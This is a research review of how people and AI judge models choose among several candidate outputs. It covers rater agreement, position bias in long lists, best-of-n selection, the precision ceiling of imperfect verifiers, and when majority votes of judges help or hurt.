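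Ranking several outputs at once produces more comparisons from the same amount of reading. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, for which labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. *HREF* raters spent 180 seconds on a pair, and at that rate, judging 36 pairs separately would take 108 minutes. If reading one response takes half as long as judging a pair, a labeller could read all nine in 13.5 minutes.

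These estimates leave out the time a labeller needs to rank nine responses and reread any they have forgotten. The 36 comparisons also provide less information than 36 independent judgements, because a labeller who misreads one response could get all eight of its comparisons wrong.

In best-worst scaling, the rater sees a small set, often four items, and marks only the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs, all except the middle two. With eight items they determine only 13 of 28, so the method is less efficient with large sets. *Baby Bear* (2024) proposes repeating the procedure to build a full ranking. There is little direct evidence on how well raters agree, or how long they take, when they use this method to judge model outputs.

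Raters can also score each output separately, but some use the ends of the scale much more than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, the share of scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another. The correlation between each person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 when raters scored outputs separately, and from 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs.

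### How often raters agree

Two people comparing the same pair of model outputs usually agree about 65% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group who had produced none of the training data agreed on 77.3%. In *HREF*, average agreement was 67%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. Agreement also depends on the criterion. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, raters agreed 70% of the time on which response was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful.

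Agreement looks much lower when raters choose from more than two outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers and hired labellers each picked the best of four outputs. They made the same choice 38% of the time when judging the sentiment of a text and 46% of the time when judging summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that labellers and researchers agreed about 73% of the time when comparing pairs of summaries.

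Most of that difference probably comes from the number of options. If two raters' impressions have a correlation of 0.5, and quality and errors are normally distributed, the raters pick the same output 46% of the time when choosing among four and 67% of the time when choosing between two. The 38% agreement on sentiment would likewise be about 61% with two options. The later project therefore seems to have improved agreement on summaries by about six percentage points, rather than the 27 between the raw figures.

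Rankings need a similar conversion. In *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024), three annotators each ranked three explanations in 104 tasks. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was only 0.167. Tau is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so they agreed on about 58% of pairs. Two of the annotators agreed more closely with each other, with a tau of 0.42, or 71% of pairs. The annotators also answered 25 other questions in each task, which probably made it harder to concentrate, but the paper's explanation for the disagreement is personal taste.

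Choosing among outputs is especially hard for human raters in best-of-n, because all the candidates come from one model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest pairs, which compared a model's summary with one written by a person. They agreed on only about 65% when both summaries came from the same model, with a high degree of randomness. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time.

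The same project provides a small test of the jury theorem. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers' errors had been independent and the researchers always right, agreement would have risen to 81%. But the researchers disagreed with one another about as often as the labellers did, and if they also made errors as often, the expected figure falls to about 78%. Voting therefore removed nearly as much of the labellers' individual error as it could have, but it could not reveal any preference they shared with the researchers, such as a liking for longer summaries.

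### Experiments that change the number of outputs

Few studies vary how many AI outputs a person sees and also record whether the person chose well. In the most direct of these, *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to choose the best AI-generated drone design for each of three jobs, from sets of 2, 8 and 16. Each student saw every set with pictures alone, with performance figures alone and with both. The researchers used a flight simulation to identify the best design, giving equal weight to hover time, cost and two measures of lift.

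Students were less accurate with 8 or 16 designs than with 2, regardless of how the researchers presented them. With figures alone, nearly all the students chose the better of 2 designs, but only 66 (42%) chose the best of 16. Someone who is right 97% of the time with 2 options should still be right at least two thirds of the time with 16 if their skill stays the same, so this looks like a real decline in judgement.

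However, each set belonged to a different problem, and the problems were not equally hard. In the set of two, the better drone hovered twice as long as the other, lifted nearly twice as much and cost less, so choosing it involved no trade-off. In the set of sixteen, one drone could lift 154 kg, while another could lift only 66 kg but hovered slightly longer and cost $160 less. Students who cared more about one of these qualities could reasonably disagree with the official answer.

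Xu and colleagues suggest that large sets exceeded the students' working memory, and they recommend showing fewer designs at once. They also acknowledge that the number of designs was not their main variable. Their data can't separate its effect from the difficulty of the problems. The effect of presentation is clearer, because the designs stayed the same. Adding pictures to the numbers led 55 students to switch from the better of the two drones to a more conventional-looking one.

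*Give Me a Choice* (2024) tested a decision-support system in which an AI narrowed people's options to one, two, four or six actions. Average accuracy appeared to fall as the number of actions rose, but the differences between two, four and six were not statistically significant. A small decline could have gone unnoticed. The extra actions may also have been easy to reject, and so have done little harm.

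Studies of writing assistants vary the number of suggestions more cleanly but don't measure whether people choose the best one. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021) had 156 people write emails with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases on screen.

| Suggestions shown | Time to choose one | Lists from which the writer took a phrase | Accepted phrases later edited |
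|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 seconds | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 4.0 seconds | 15% | 20% |
| 6 | 5.5 seconds | 19% | 18% |

Writers were more likely to find a usable suggestion in a longer list, and they edited it less often, which suggests that it fitted better. But as the list grew, the time they spent per suggestion fell from 2.4 seconds to 0.9. With six suggestions, they took the first one 5.8% of the time and the last 1.6%. Position bias may explain this difference, though the system may have put its best suggestions first.

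Longer lists also slowed writing. An email took 247 seconds on average with six suggestions, compared with 188 with one and 196 with none. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) found that sentence suggestions did not save significant time compared with writing unaided, possibly because choosing among them took up the time saved on writing. In *Choice Over Control* (2023), people accepted suggestions more often when they saw three than when they saw one, but the time they took did not differ significantly.

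An experiment could settle how the number of outputs affects raters' skill by giving them random subsets of different sizes from the same outputs, with a known best one, and comparing their accuracy with the fixed-skill baseline. Until someone runs it for long model outputs, the best evidence comes from the studies of sums and snacks, which suggest that raters will leave more outputs unread as the set grows.

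If raters stop before the end of a list, the harm to the group's choice would depend on the order in which they see the answers. If every rater sees the same order, a good answer near the end gets few votes, and hiring more raters doesn't help. If each rater sees a different order, every answer gets fewer readers, and more raters can make up for that.

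## AI judges that read all the candidates together

A judge model processes its whole prompt before it answers, so it can't skip candidates as a paid rater can. If people choose badly from long lists only because they skip options, judge models should do much better. Lin and colleagues tested how language models choose as the number of options grows.

### From 5 options to 640

Every list had exactly one right option. The tasks included finding the right passage for a multi-step question from the HotpotQA dataset, picking a diagnosis using hospital records from the MIMIC database, ranking search results, and classifying scientific papers. Options averaged about 9 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the paper-classification task and 116 in the diagnosis task.

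The main experiments used lists of 5 to 160 options, 200 questions per task, and mostly small open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families. Lin and colleagues then repeated the HotpotQA test with 1,000 questions. They also extended the medical lists to 640 options and added GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from OpenAI.

In every task, accuracy fell as the lists grew. The researchers asked models to reason step by step, criticise their first choice, study sample questions with answers, or compare options two at a time. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but none stopped the decline.

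### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Even a selector with constant skill becomes less accurate as options are added. The next table therefore shows how accurate each model would be on longer lists if its d′ stayed at the value that fits its accuracy with 5 options. These predictions are this reference's own calculations. The last column repeats the calculation with the longer-tailed errors implied by the exponential formula used to train reward models.

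| Task and model | Options | Accuracy with 5 | Accuracy on the longer list | Constant skill, normal errors | Constant skill, longer-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-30B | 160 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 90.5% | 78.1% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 160 | 95.3% | 62.2% | 65.5% | 33.8% |
| HotpotQA, Phi-4-mini | 160 | 88.0% | 28.7% | 42.8% | 15.6% |
| Medical, Phi-4-mini | 160 | 85.0% | 9.0% | 36.6% | 12.5% |
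| Medical, GPT-5.4 | 160 | 98.5% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 62.3% |
| Medical, GPT-5.4 | 320 | 98.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% | 45.2% |
| Medical, GPT-5.4 | 640 | 98.5% | 49.0% | 71.8% | 29.1% |

If errors are normally distributed, arithmetic explains the whole fall for Qwen3-30B on HotpotQA. It also explains 30 of the 33 points that Llama lost, and the other three are within sampling error. For Phi-4-mini, it explains only 45 of the 59 points lost on HotpotQA and 48 of the 76 lost on the medical task. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, therefore shows the clearest sign of worse judgement.

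For GPT-5.4, the arithmetic of having more options accounts for 15 of the 21 points lost at 160 options, but only 27 of the 50 lost at 640. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on the model's accuracy with 5 options, which was 98.5% on 200 questions, or only three errors. Its true accuracy with 5 options could be anywhere from about 96% to 99.7%, so the prediction for 640 options could range from about 51% to 90%. Fitting d′ to its accuracy with 160 options gives a firmer prediction of about 64% for 640 options. The observed accuracy was 49%, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference.

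The shape of the error distribution matters more than any of these factors. If errors have the longer tail, most of these models did better on long lists than constant skill predicts, and only Phi-4-mini on the medical task fell short, by a few points. Accounting for differences in difficulty between questions has the opposite effect, because a baseline based on average accuracy is too low when difficulty varies. These totals therefore can't show whether the models' judgement got worse. Experiments that change the prompt while keeping the number of options fixed are more informative.

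### Longer prompts and smaller margins

Adding options also lengthens the prompt, and language models sometimes do worse with long prompts. To test the effect of length, Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without adding options. On HotpotQA, this hardly affected Llama or Qwen3-30B, and Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose by about six points on average. On the medical task, all three models lost accuracy, by 2.5 to 6.5 points on average. Making the wrong options wordier didn't consistently reproduce the decline seen with more options. In the paper-classification task, accuracy fell as options were added, even though 160 options fit in a prompt of about 1,400 tokens.

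Length alone therefore can't explain the results up to 160 options. The evidence is weaker for 640 medical options, because they take up about 74,000 tokens, nearly ten times as long as the longest filler. The filler was also one short neutral passage repeated many times, which is probably easier to ignore than a plausible diagnosis.

Lin and colleagues also examined the probability that each model gave to each option's number as its answer. They measured the gap in log probability between the right option and the most probable wrong one. The gap shrank as lists grew, mainly because the right option's log probability fell sharply while those of the wrong options stayed fairly stable. They interpret this as a collapse of confidence in the right answer.

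Arithmetic can produce much the same pattern, because the probabilities of all the options can't add up to more than 1. Suppose a model divides probability in proportion to weights, with 88 for the right option and 3 for each of four wrong ones. The right option gets 88%. With 159 such wrong options it gets about 16%, although no option's weight has changed. If the wrong options' weights vary, the highest of 159 will also be higher than the highest of four, which can keep the top wrong score steady while the right one falls. The shrinking gap describes how the errors arise, but it isn't separate evidence that the models' judgement got worse.

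### Early options are hard to displace

The evidence that position affects a model's choices is stronger. The right answers were spread evenly through the lists, so each fifth of a list should have received about 20% of a model's choices. On the medical task with 160 options, the first fifth received 46% of the choices from Qwen3-30B, 69% from Phi-4-mini and 81% from Llama. The last fifth received 9%, 3% and 1%.

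These shares limit how accurate the models could have been. Llama chose from the last four fifths only 19% of the time, although 80% of the right answers were there. Even if all those choices were correct and it found every right answer in the first fifth, its accuracy would be at most about 39%. The same calculation gives a limit of 49% for Phi-4-mini and 76% for Qwen3-30B.

Lin and colleagues tested whether models favor early options only when guessing, which could be harmless. They kept the wrong options fixed and moved the right one. Llama chose the right option less often the later it appeared, and the difference grew with the length of the list. This is a defect however the errors were distributed, because the options were the same each time.

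In a related experiment, researchers first found which wrong option a model preferred when the right one was missing, then inserted the right one at different places in the list. The model usually switched to the right option when it appeared early in the list. It switched less often when the right option came later, although some stronger models did slightly better again when it was near the very end.

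A bias toward small answer numbers doesn't explain the early options' advantage, which remained when the researchers numbered the list backwards. Lower attention to later options doesn't explain it either. "Attention" here means the weights that determine how much each piece of text influences a language model's processing of other pieces. In HotpotQA lists of 80 options, Llama spread these weights fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more weight to later options, yet both mostly chose early ones. Lin and colleagues don't claim to have found the underlying cause.

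### Splitting and shuffling the list

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. The first splits the list into small groups, has the model choose a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners until one is left. The second gives the model the whole list in several random orders and, if its choices differ, has it choose among them. They report that both methods raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points at 160 options on HotpotQA and on the medical task. They compared costs separately, using Llama on HotpotQA with 160 options.

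| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the full list | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Splitting | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |
| Shuffling | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |

Splitting was faster than shuffling despite needing more calls, because each call was short and many could run at the same time.

The result for shuffling needs checking. When the researchers repeated the test on the same model, task and list length, using five different sets of random orders, accuracy averaged 54.4% and hardly varied. That is 22 points below the figure in the table and slightly worse than a single reading. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The gain from splitting was also smaller in this comparison, at 13.5 points rather than 20.

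Splitting can help even if a model judges long lists as well as short ones. The 42 calls correspond to groups of five, so the right option competes directly with only about a dozen rivals instead of 159. If Llama's errors were independent in every round, its accuracy with 5 options implies that splitting would succeed about 86% of the time. If it repeated the same errors every time, splitting would do no better than a single reading of all the options with no loss of skill on the longer list, or about 65%. The observed 71% is much closer to 65%, which suggests that a model that wrongly picks an option once will often pick it again. The comparison is rough, because the 71% comes from 200 questions and Llama's accuracy with 5 options comes from 1,000.

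An option that loses an early round can't return, as in any knockout tournament. Groups of 10 or 20 generally worked better than smaller ones. With shuffling, a moderate number of orders worked best, and adding more sometimes reduced accuracy slightly. With both methods, accuracy still fell as the list got longer.

### Picking the sound research report

The options in these tests were mostly short passages and labels. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) used longer and more realistic material, the work of AI agents that search the web and write research reports. A language model inserted one specific flaw, such as an invented citation, into a copy of an agent's record of its steps or its final report, and human annotators checked the results. A good judge should prefer the original to the flawed copy.

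AI judges often failed even at this. When they scored the two versions separately, the best judge for each kind of material scored the original higher in 46% of cases where the flaw was in the agent's reasoning, 55% where it was in its tool use, and 48% where it was in the final report. These figures can be below 50% because a tie counts as a failure.

Accuracy fell further when the original had to beat four to seven flawed copies at once. It fell most for records of the agent's steps, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of comparing several long records. But its formula counts a success whenever the original scores higher than every copy. If the judge scored each version separately, as the formula implies, each extra copy added another chance for a flawed version to tie or beat the original. A judge that is right on 55% of pairs, with normally distributed errors and no ties, would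 pick the original from six versions only about 21% of the time, even if its skill didn't change. The result is a reason for caution in using these judges for best-of-n, but it doesn't show that longer lists confuse them.

### When the list is the rubric

Order can affect which candidate wins even when the judge sees only one candidate at a time. A rubric that describes scores from 1 to 5 is a list of options, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of that list matters. Six open models scored responses with the rubric in its usual order and in ten rotated orders that put every score in every position equally often.

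The preferred position differed between models. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose whichever score was listed last in the rubric 31% of the time and whichever was listed first 12% of the time, compared with an expected 20% for each. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the score listed first. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference.

The researchers then compared the candidate that scored highest in the usual order with the one that had the highest average score across the rotated orders. With four candidates per prompt, the winner changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Both extremes came from GPT-OSS-20B, on different datasets. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall preference for any position, but its winner still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts, because small changes in score can reorder candidates with similar scores.

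These percentages measure agreement, so they don't show how much using the usual order reduced quality. Averaging over orders improved the match with human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worsened it. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the improvement from averaging over ten. Every set had four candidates, so the experiment doesn't test whether the problem grows with n. But closer competition in larger sets should make such switches more common.

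### Early positions for people and for models

People and judge models both tend to favour options listed early, but probably for different reasons. In the experiments with sums and snacks, people missed good options mainly because they never looked at them. Lin and colleagues' models processed the whole list but still gave later options too little weight. Paying raters more might make them read more carefully, but nothing comparable would help a model that has already read everything.

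The size of judges' preference for earlier responses varies widely. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve judge models on pairs of responses, showing each pair in both orders. The judges chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. When judges in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranked five responses, each position came top between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position had no effect. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found that a small Llama model even favoured later positions in lists of 15 to 50 films.

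Direct comparisons with people also give conflicting results. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), where judges compared pairs of spoken dialogues, human judges had almost no preference for either position, while Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat favoured the first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), by Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, describes an AI version of the music-market experiment. Each of 13 models played thousands of listeners, who picked 4 of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Most models chose almost evenly from all parts of the list, and position had a much larger effect on people.

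The models were far more sensitive to what others had chosen. When they could see how often each title had already been recommended, their choices moved away from their independent judgements about nine times as far as people's did when titles were in random order, and four times as far when the most popular titles came first. More capable models generally moved less. The comparison with people is loose, because the people listened to different songs and decided which to download. It still suggests that showing a judge model other judges' votes could do more harm than the order of the candidates.

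In one study, the benefit of reading six responses together seems to have outweighed the judge's bias toward some positions. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o rank six responses to each prompt in a single reading. Its ranking agreed with human judges on about 86% of pairs, compared with about 83% when it scored each response separately. Ranking the responses directly was also more accurate than first comparing every pair within the same prompt, although it produced the strongest position bias of the list methods tested.

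### Many samples from one model

Lists with one right answer and many planted wrong ones differ from the sets that best-of-n produces. When one model samples all the candidates, the expected share of correct ones is the same for any number of candidates. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, a set of 5 contains 3 correct answers on average and a set of 160 contains 96, and a judge can pick any of them and be right. The samples may also repeat the same mistake, which can make a wrong answer look better supported than it would in a list of unrelated wrong options.

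In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write 64 solutions to each of 256 competition mathematics problems. The same model then read summaries of the solutions in groups and picked a winner from each group, repeating this with the winners until one remained. The final choice was correct 72.1% of the time with groups of two, 72.6% with four, 72.3% with eight and 72.1% with sixteen.

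Reading sixteen solutions together worked as well as comparing pairs, and took 5 comparisons instead of 63. QwQ-32B's solutions were correct 60.0% of the time on average, and at least one of the 64 was correct for 85.2% of the problems, so the judge's recovery was about 48%. All 64 solutions were available in every case, so this experiment tests the effect of group size, not of the total number of candidates.

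Another experiment in the same paper did vary the total number of solutions. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, wrote 4, 8 or 16 solutions and then ran as many rounds of judging as there were solutions. Accuracy rose from 82.4% with 4 solutions to 85.9% with 8 and 87.1% with 16. Some of this gain may come from the extra rounds of judging. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found a similar rise when judges scored open-ended answers. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 samples to 17.2 with 40.

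These gains depend heavily on the judge's skill. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) had a small model write eight solutions to each of 30 competition problems. Its solutions were right 45% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right for 70% of the problems. When the small model chose among its own solutions, it picked a correct one only 49% of the time, a recovery of about 14%. A model about five times as large reached 66%. The small model came within a point of that after training on sets of 2 to 16 solutions with a reward for picking a correct one. Training can therefore partly fix poor selection from a list.

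In these tests, no judge read more than sixteen full solutions or summaries at once. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues used groups because longer sets would not fit in QwQ-32B's limit of 40,960 tokens. Lin and colleagues found the largest position effects in much longer lists, so a judge that handles sixteen real samples well could still neglect the later ones in a set of 160.

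## AI judges and tests that score candidates one at a time

A judge that scores each candidate in a separate session can't neglect the later candidates in a set of 160, because it never sees them as a list. Apart from random variation, an answer gets the same score whether there are four candidates or four thousand, so the number of candidates doesn't affect how well the judge can tell two given answers apart.

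Adding candidates changes which answers compete for first place. The winner of a small set often has an ordinary score, but as the set grows, the winner's score becomes one of the highest the judge gives. If those top scores are a poor guide to quality, adding candidates may stop helping or even make the chosen answer worse.

### Ties and weak ranking

Scoring candidates separately can work poorly even with four candidates. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and ties caused much of the shortfall. GPT-5 gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, while the reference scores were equal for only 16.1%.

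The judge could often tell which response was better even when it had given both the same score. Landesberg looked at 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally although the reference scores favoured one response. When asked to compare the two directly, GPT-5 picked one in 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. This explains most of direct comparison's advantage on pairs.

With four candidates, the advantage disappeared. Landesberg had judges make all six comparisons among four responses and set the results against four separate scores.

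| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons | Recovery, comparisons at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as the separate scores and still did worse. These samples are small, however, and comparisons did better in a larger but incomplete analysis of 3,741 prompts, with a recovery of 51.3% versus 20.7% for separate scores. Hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons, so neither result is conclusive.

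With separate scores, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% on the 40 prompts and 20.7% on the 3,741, so the figure depends heavily on the prompts, the candidates and the reference scores. Adding one deliberately unhelpful response to each set in the main experiment raised recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, because almost any judge can reject such a response. Candidates that all come from one model are harder to separate. In a pilot with four responses from one Llama model to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was only 2.2%, although its overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.70. That figure is rough because the pilot was small, but best-of-n normally uses candidates from a single model. The five judges that Landesberg compared all had higher recovery, but their task was easier because their candidates came from different models or instructions.

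Ties matter more as the number of candidates grows. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, so a large set will usually contain several candidates with the top score, and the system picks among them at random. Once nearly every set contains a candidate with the top score, adding more candidates cannot improve the average pick. At that point, the judge works like a pass/fail test that only candidates with the top score pass.

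### The precision ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for selection by a test of this kind. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, and the test accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Then a sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and it is accepted, whether correct or not, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p).

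The system draws n independent samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. All n samples fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. An accepted answer is correct with probability a/s, however many others passed. Multiplying the two gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The ratio a/s is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. As n grows, the other factor rises towards 1, so the chance of success rises towards a/s. Submitting the first accepted answer has the same chance of success as picking an accepted answer at random, so drawing more samples once one is accepted brings no benefit.

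For example, if a model is right 30% of the time and a verifier misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, then a = 0.27, s = 0.34 and the ceiling is 79%.

| n | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing | At least one sample is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 12% | 44% | 51% |
| 4 | 64% | 17% | 19% | 76% |
| 8 | 77% | 20% | 4% | 94% |
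| 16 | 79% | 21% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

With one sample, the verifier reduces the number of correct answers, because it rejects some of them and there is no other answer to use instead. Iyengar found the same effect with a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. Submitting every first attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues, but submitting only those that a judge model rated at least 50% likely to be right resolved 25.1%.

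The formula counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, but wrong submissions rise from 7% to 21% in the table. If the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 3.9 times the benefit of a correct one, each further attempt worsens the average result, even though the success rate keeps rising.

The ceiling is lower on hard problems. If the model is right only 3% of the time, the same verifier's ceiling drops from 79% to 22%, because most of the answers that pass are wrong. A verifier's precision therefore varies from problem to problem.

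Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, shows how large the loss can be on real questions. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school maths questions, and 20.9% of the answers were right. Hou then selected among the 32 answers using a verifier that was perfect except that its verdicts were reversed at random at a set rate. The last column gives the ceiling on accuracy if the model had a 20.9% chance of being right on every question.

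| Verdicts reversed | Best-of-32 accuracy | Recovery | Ceiling for equally hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 57% | 70% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 14% | 38% |
| 50% | 21.1% | 0% | 21% |

A verifier that is right nine times out of ten therefore lost 43% of the possible gain. Accuracy was lower than in the last column because some questions were harder than others. On questions that the model rarely got right, nearly every answer that passed was wrong, and on some questions none of the 32 answers was correct.

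Hou attributes the loss partly to close competition among the highest-scoring candidates. That explanation suits graded scores better than this experiment's pass-or-fail verdicts, and the precision ceiling is enough to account for the loss. Hou also used the verdicts to train the model, and reversing 10% of them did no measurable harm to training. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors largely cancel, whereas selection may depend on a single false pass.

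Another verifier in the same study checked only whether an answer had the required format. Its best-of-32 accuracy was 21.3%, almost the same as picking at random.

### Which wrong answers pass

A pass after many failures deserves less trust than an early one, because false positives are a larger share of passes on hard problems. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mining or Synthesis?* by having human experts recheck maths solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to get a pass, and also had two judge models check the solutions.

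| Attempts needed | Wrong according to human experts | Wrong according to DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Wrong according to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

Problems that need more attempts are harder, so correct solutions to them are rarer. The extra attempts did not make the verifier less accurate. Rao and colleagues describe many of the false positives as lucky guesses that reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning.

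Their formula implies a much steeper rise than they observed. If wrong solutions always had the same chance of passing, the share of false positives would triple as the pass rate fell from one in two to one in four. Perhaps wrong solutions to harder problems are less likely to pass, or perhaps the number of attempts is only a rough guide to difficulty.

About half of the late passes were still correct, so a user for whom a wrong answer is no worse than no answer has reason to keep sampling. False positives matter more when the accepted solutions become training data, which was Rao and colleagues' main concern. The judge models found a quarter to a half as many errors as the experts did, so a developer who used another model to check the verifier would greatly underestimate the number of false positives.

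Changing the model that writes the answers can also change how often wrong ones pass. Iyengar compared two sets of tests for the same programming exercises, counting a program as wrong if it failed the more thorough set. The ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. A stronger model also writes more correct programs, so its ceiling isn't necessarily lower, but a precision measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's.

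### Why proof checkers largely escape the ceiling

A formal proof checker tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If it never accepts an invalid proof, f is zero, a equals s, and the ceiling is 100%. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − tp)ⁿ, so success approaches certainty as n grows on any problem the model has some chance of solving. The checker may reject some valid proofs, for instance because they take too long to check, but this only increases the number of attempts needed.

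A very small error rate does little harm on most problems. Iyengar proves that false positives can lower the success rate by at most n × f, where n is the number of attempts and f is the share of wrong answers that pass the test. If a checker accepts one wrong proof in a million, the loss over a thousand attempts is at most a tenth of a percentage point. If an ordinary unit test accepts one wrong program in a hundred, the loss over eight attempts could be up to eight percentage points.

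The remaining risk lies mainly outside the checker. Someone has to translate the problem into formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different statement. More attempts don't correct the translation, and if the error made the problem easier, they may find a proof of the easier version sooner. A rare bug in the checker would matter most on very hard problems, where valid proofs are also rare. If valid proofs and exploits of the bug each turn up once in a million attempts, half of the accepted proofs are invalid.

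### When more judges make matters worse

Developers often try to improve a verifier by taking a majority vote of several judge models. This works if the judges make different mistakes, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. But if most judges accept the same wrong answer, a majority vote accepts it more often than a single judge would.

Iyengar gives the exact condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates at which one judge accepts correct and wrong answers, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the rates for a majority of k judges. The vote lowers the precision ceiling if

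Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

that is, if voting multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by more than it multiplies the acceptance of correct ones.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of the answers are correct. All judges accept the same 90% of these, so voting doesn't change which correct answers are accepted. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing. A judge accepts a convincing wrong answer 75% of the time and any other wrong answer 5% of the time, so a single judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers. A large panel accepts about 60% of them, because it accepts nearly all the convincing ones and almost none of the others. Moving from one judge to a large panel therefore lowers the ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, from 56% to 50%.

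The result is different if each judge accepts a correct answer 60% of the time, independently of the others. A large panel then accepts nearly all correct answers, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%, although the panel still accepts more wrong answers than a single judge would.

Iyengar tested this on a Llama model's answers to two sets of questions, using eight models as judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell for 61% of the problems, but the average stayed the same, and success changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

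On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

So on these questions, extra judges either improved the average result or made no noticeable difference. They can still be a poor use of money. When each judge call cost as much as writing another answer, always using nine calls gave a success rate 1.7 points below the best possible plan on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below on GPQA. Using one call nearly matched the best plan on MATH-500 but fell 2.6 points short on GPQA.

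A judge is especially likely to share the errors of the model that wrote the answers if it is the same model. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each problem and then score them. Taking its top-scored solution gave 62.2% accuracy on olympiad problems, compared with 65.4% for choosing the most common answer and 79.1% for a perfect selector. On GPQA, the three figures were 26.3%, 33.3% and 53.0%. Self-scoring beat choosing the most common answer on only one of seven benchmarks, by 0.1 percentage points.

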